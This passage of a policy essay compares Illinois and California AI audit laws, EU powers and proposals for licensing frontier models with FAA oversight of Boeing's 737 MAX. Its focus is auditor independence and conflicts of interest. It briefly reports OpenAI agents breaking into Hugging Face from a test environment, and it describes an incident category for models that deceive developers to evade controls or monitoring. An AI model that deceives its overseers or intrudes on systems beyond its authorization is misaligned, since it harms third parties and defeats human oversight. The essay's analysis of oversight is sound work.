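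Each company must publish a safety framework for these risks and follow it. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls, including the authority the company gives the senior staff in charge.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether a model helps novices make a known virus, and to add filters if the model raises their success rate by half. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, read the result correctly and switched on the filters. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether half is the right threshold. The aviation equivalent would be confirming that a manufacturer tested a bracket at the load it had chosen. If the AI company doubles the threshold a year later, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor then checks its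 conduct against the new threshold. An audit like this might not have caught the problems with MCAS, since Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

The company appoints the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have demonstrated its competence to do the work. But the audit provisions do not require the state to approve the choice or stop a company from hiring a different auditor after a critical report. By contrast, the FAA has had to approve every new member of Boeing's ODA unit since 2022.

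Auditors may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

State officials see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The company makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them. The audit provisions give officials no right to the full text, although the Act exempts any full copies they hold from public-records requests. An FAA inspector may read the records of Boeing's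 unit at any time, but the Illinois officials who could act on the most worrying part of an audit may never read it if it reveals a trade secret.

Companies must also send the emergency agency a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a full catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so under this law the company's duty to report the break-in would probably have depended on whether the agents had also deceived OpenAI. An aircraft manufacturer's disclosure duties, by contrast, do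 not depend on whether anyone has been hurt.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $3 million is only 0.6 percent of annual revenue. The emergency agency reviews incident reports and will publish an annual summary from 2029, but the audit and reporting provisions do not require it to test models. If the attorney general doubted an auditor's conclusion, the state would have to find its own experts to dispute it.

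### California's rules for the auditors

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, CIO Dive reported. The first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The state therefore has some control over who may use the title, but the law does not require companies to hire one of these organizations.

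Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a reason to hire one of these organizations. The first would have let a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or damage by showing that one of them had certified the model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. Dropping the protection probably means less business for the auditors, but it also removes an incentive for companies to seek out the organization most likely to certify their models.

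The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law must register first. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its methods, any accreditations and a description of its services. It does not have to pass a test, and registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors may not review their own work, and they must state what they could not examine, which would help readers judge a report based on incomplete files. The public can report misconduct, and the law protects an audit firm's employees who do so.

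The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to send the state a copy. Under the law, reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest.

California's rules on changing jobs are stricter for people who leave an AI company to audit it than for auditors who leave to join one. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law only prohibits them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company soon after signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

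### Public powers and private promises

Europe has gone further by giving a public body the right to evaluate models itself. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also tell a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

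An expert appointed by the Commission answers to the Commission, and the developer cannot replace an expert whose questions it dislikes. In this respect the European system is closer to the FAA's power to make findings with its own engineers than to anything in the Illinois or California laws. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which needs the FAA's approval, an AI company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. How useful the Commission's powers are depends on the staff available to exercise them, as with the FAA's right to inspect Boeing at any time.

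Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers before the MAX investigations. The institute has tested models before release, but only with their developers' agreement. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, has also tested unreleased models under agreements with companies. AI companies don't pay the staff of either body, but both bodies depend on the companies for access, and a company that agrees to one test can refuse the next or allow less time for it.

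In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. On 29 September, several large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. An embedded evaluator could have an advantage over an annual auditor. In June 2016, Boeing's engineers noticed that MCAS was activating repeatedly, discussed it and dismissed it, all within nine days. An evaluator working alongside them might have heard about it at the time, while an auditor arriving the following spring would have had to find the emails. But a company can withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and signatories can leave the accord without breaking any law.

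### Whether paid auditors have the designee's conflict of interest

Boeing decided the pay and promotions of the engineers who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf. An AI company does not decide these for the staff of an independent audit firm, but it can decide whether the firm gets next year's contract.

Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing one AI company, and its chance of renewal is 90 percent after a favourable report but 50 percent after a critical one. A critical report then costs the firm an average of $800,000 of next year's income (0.4 × $2 million). The rules in Illinois and California prohibit fees that depend on the result, but they do not affect this calculation, which assumes the same fee this year either way. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can withstand losing one. Few companies have trained a model large enough for the Illinois law to apply,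 so a firm that specializes in auditing them might have only three or four clients.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes how a similar arrangement failed in finance. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers. By then American regulators had begun writing ratings into their rules, so borrowers needed a good one to sell their debt to banks and pension funds. The energy company Enron kept a high rating until it went bankrupt in 2001. In 2008 the agencies cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight.

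Concern for reputation did not prevent this. After Standard & Poor's hurt its reputation by withdrawing faulty ratings, it issued more optimistic ratings than its competitors did. The outside experts who reviewed the FAA in 1980 had counted on engineers' concern for their professional reputations to keep designees in check. The ratings case suggests that a firm may repair its reputation with clients rather than with the public.

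Payment, legal protection and weak oversight all contributed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, shielded the rating agencies from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. When Congress gave the commission more power over the agencies in 2006, it barred the commission from regulating the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. Regulators could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because too many rules depended on its ratings. The FAA had the same difficulty with Boeing's ODA, which it could end at any time but could not easily replace.

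Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a field experiment described in a 2013 paper, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging whether a company has tested an AI model properly. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors behave differently when the companies they audit no longer choose them.

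Neither Illinois nor California assigns auditors or pools their fees, although Illinois could do so with little new administration. From 2027, large developers must pay Illinois a fee and file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a large model there. The state could collect the cost of the audit in the same way and choose the auditor itself.

Even a fully independent auditor may know too little. The Boeing engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor knew to ask from working on the aircraft. That engineer's position was compromised, but an outsider would probably not have known what to ask. A good arrangement would give employees a safe way to tell an independent auditor what they know. Illinois requires protection for employees who raise safety concerns, and since 2020 Boeing's unit members have had the right to contact the FAA directly.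 The FAA's delays in closing complaints about undue pressure show that whoever receives such reports also needs to respond quickly.

### Regulators for hire

Clark and Hadfield proposed a more ambitious use of private checkers while both had ties to OpenAI. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. In their system, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private organizations to work out how to achieve them. These organizations compete for customers, and companies must buy regulation from one of them. The government checks whether each organization achieves the required results and can withdraw its licence. Unlike under AI companies' safety frameworks, the company does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

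They see the 737 MAX crashes as a warning about how strong the pressure is to hand regulatory work to private parties, and how badly this goes without adequate oversight. They would give the work to independent regulators instead of the manufacturer's employees, and include the cost in the price that companies pay, so that oversight depends less on government budgets.

To illustrate, they imagine that Boeing or another manufacturer had turned its safety staff into a separate company. The FAA would have told this company to guarantee that new aircraft were safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly them within a day of study. The company would have had reason to test how MCAS could fail and how pilots would react, without managers pressing its staff to approve the aircraft quickly.

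The example also shows how hard it is to choose the right results to require. Boeing had set itself a similar training goal, which gave its employees a reason to describe MCAS as a small addition to an older system. A private regulator that had to guarantee short training might have welcomed that description. It would also have depended on Boeing for information, and perhaps for most of its income.

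Clark and Hadfield found a more encouraging precedent in medical devices. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system by an approved private auditor, whom the manufacturer pays. The programme's officials observe auditors on some visits, which neither the Illinois audit provisions nor the California laws require. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 to 2,711. This shows that companies liked having one audit instead of five, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge whether the devices had become safer. They also expected an international programme to be harder for an industry to capture, because a company would have to win over several governments at once.

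### Auditors with an auditor above them

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but make them harder to influence. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient firm, and to wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke auditors' accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies.

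Their case against companies checking their own work draws on several industries, but two of their recommendations would address what went wrong with the MAX. They warn auditors against judging one component and assuming that the result holds for the whole system, a mistake similar to the one the international panel criticized in the FAA and Boeing's review of the 737's changes. They also want each conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, the early conclusions about MCAS would have expired when Boeing expanded the system. Annual audits are too infrequent to enforce such a rule. Anthropic revised its safety policy so often in 2026 that an auditor who came once a year would have reviewed most versions too late.

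Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all developers of frontier models. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. By this scale, audits in the near future could not rule out the kind of concealment that prosecutors alleged at Boeing.

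Some of the people behind these proposals could benefit from them. Staff of UL Solutions, a product-testing business, helped write the paper, as did staff of other organizations that might carry out or support such audits. One co-author works for Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the California bill. The proposals could still be sound, and people who do the work know most about it, which is also the usual argument for designees.

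### Approval before release

Audits usually cover what a company has already done, while approval regulation bars a company from releasing a product until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's type certificate for the largest AI models. A company would need authorization before training, based on its plans, its estimates of the model's abilities, and checks of its security. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After the experiments, the regulator would decide whether the results satisfied the list and issue a document setting out how the company could use the model.

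The proposal draws on the FAA's methods and successes rather than on the failure of the MAX. It cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. Like the Special Committee's figures, that count leaves out both MAX crashes. The FAA's record is still very good, but an agency that copies its procedures will also copy the weakness those crashes exposed.

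*Certified Safe* counts writing a specific and complete list of requirements among its main difficulties. Engineers know what load will break a bracket, but nobody has a comparable list of everything an AI model must not be able to do. The MAX came close to satisfying a much more mature set of rules, and it crashed twice. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that a company might use a model internally without permission. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, suggests this is a practical problem.

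The other weakness is a shortage of expert staff. The FAA can refuse a certificate, yet it delegated most of the MAX's certification plans. A new AI agency with the same power and too few experts would have to choose between delaying every model and letting the companies' employees make its findings.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a version of this approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that AI regulation should be modeled on agencies like the FAA. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release it considered too dangerous. Either a government agency or private organizations under government inspection could do the tests. He presents the FAA as an example of the first option, although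 manufacturers' employees do much of the agency's checking. The second option is Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market.

Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, so developers would still choose their own evaluators, as in Illinois. The proposal would also have federal law override state laws on the safety functions it covered. Illinois has provided for a milder outcome, in which its officials may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict and includes independent audits.

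The largest difference between these proposals and the laws that states passed in 2026 is that the proposals would let the government block a release. A government with that power has reason to employ people who can judge when to use it. It could also misuse the power, and Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### If AI spreads slowly

All of these proposals assume that governments have to act quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but that the economy takes much longer to adopt them because organizations have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since customers and regulators ask for evidence first. They expect the largest effects to take decades, which would give institutions time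 to learn from smaller failures. They also warn that requiring licences to build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies. They would rather help society withstand failures than try to prevent each one.

If they are right, an Illinois audit that starts in 2028 and a California register that opens in 2029 are early enough. Legislators could see how the first auditors behave, then correct the rules on pay, redactions and job changes. A hastily adopted licensing system might protect the current leaders and be hard to undo.

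Their argument is stronger for risks from hospitals or banks adopting AI than for risks inside the companies that build it. AI companies adopt their own models faster than anyone else does, as the rapid growth of Claude's role in Anthropic's research suggests. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't give anyone more time to check what happens inside AI companies.

Institutions also may not use the time they have to improve their checks. In the 45 years between Congressman Brooks's hearing and the first MAX crash, the FAA acted on some of the warnings but also delegated more. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that flying became far safer over the same decades, as airlines, manufacturers and regulators learned from accidents.
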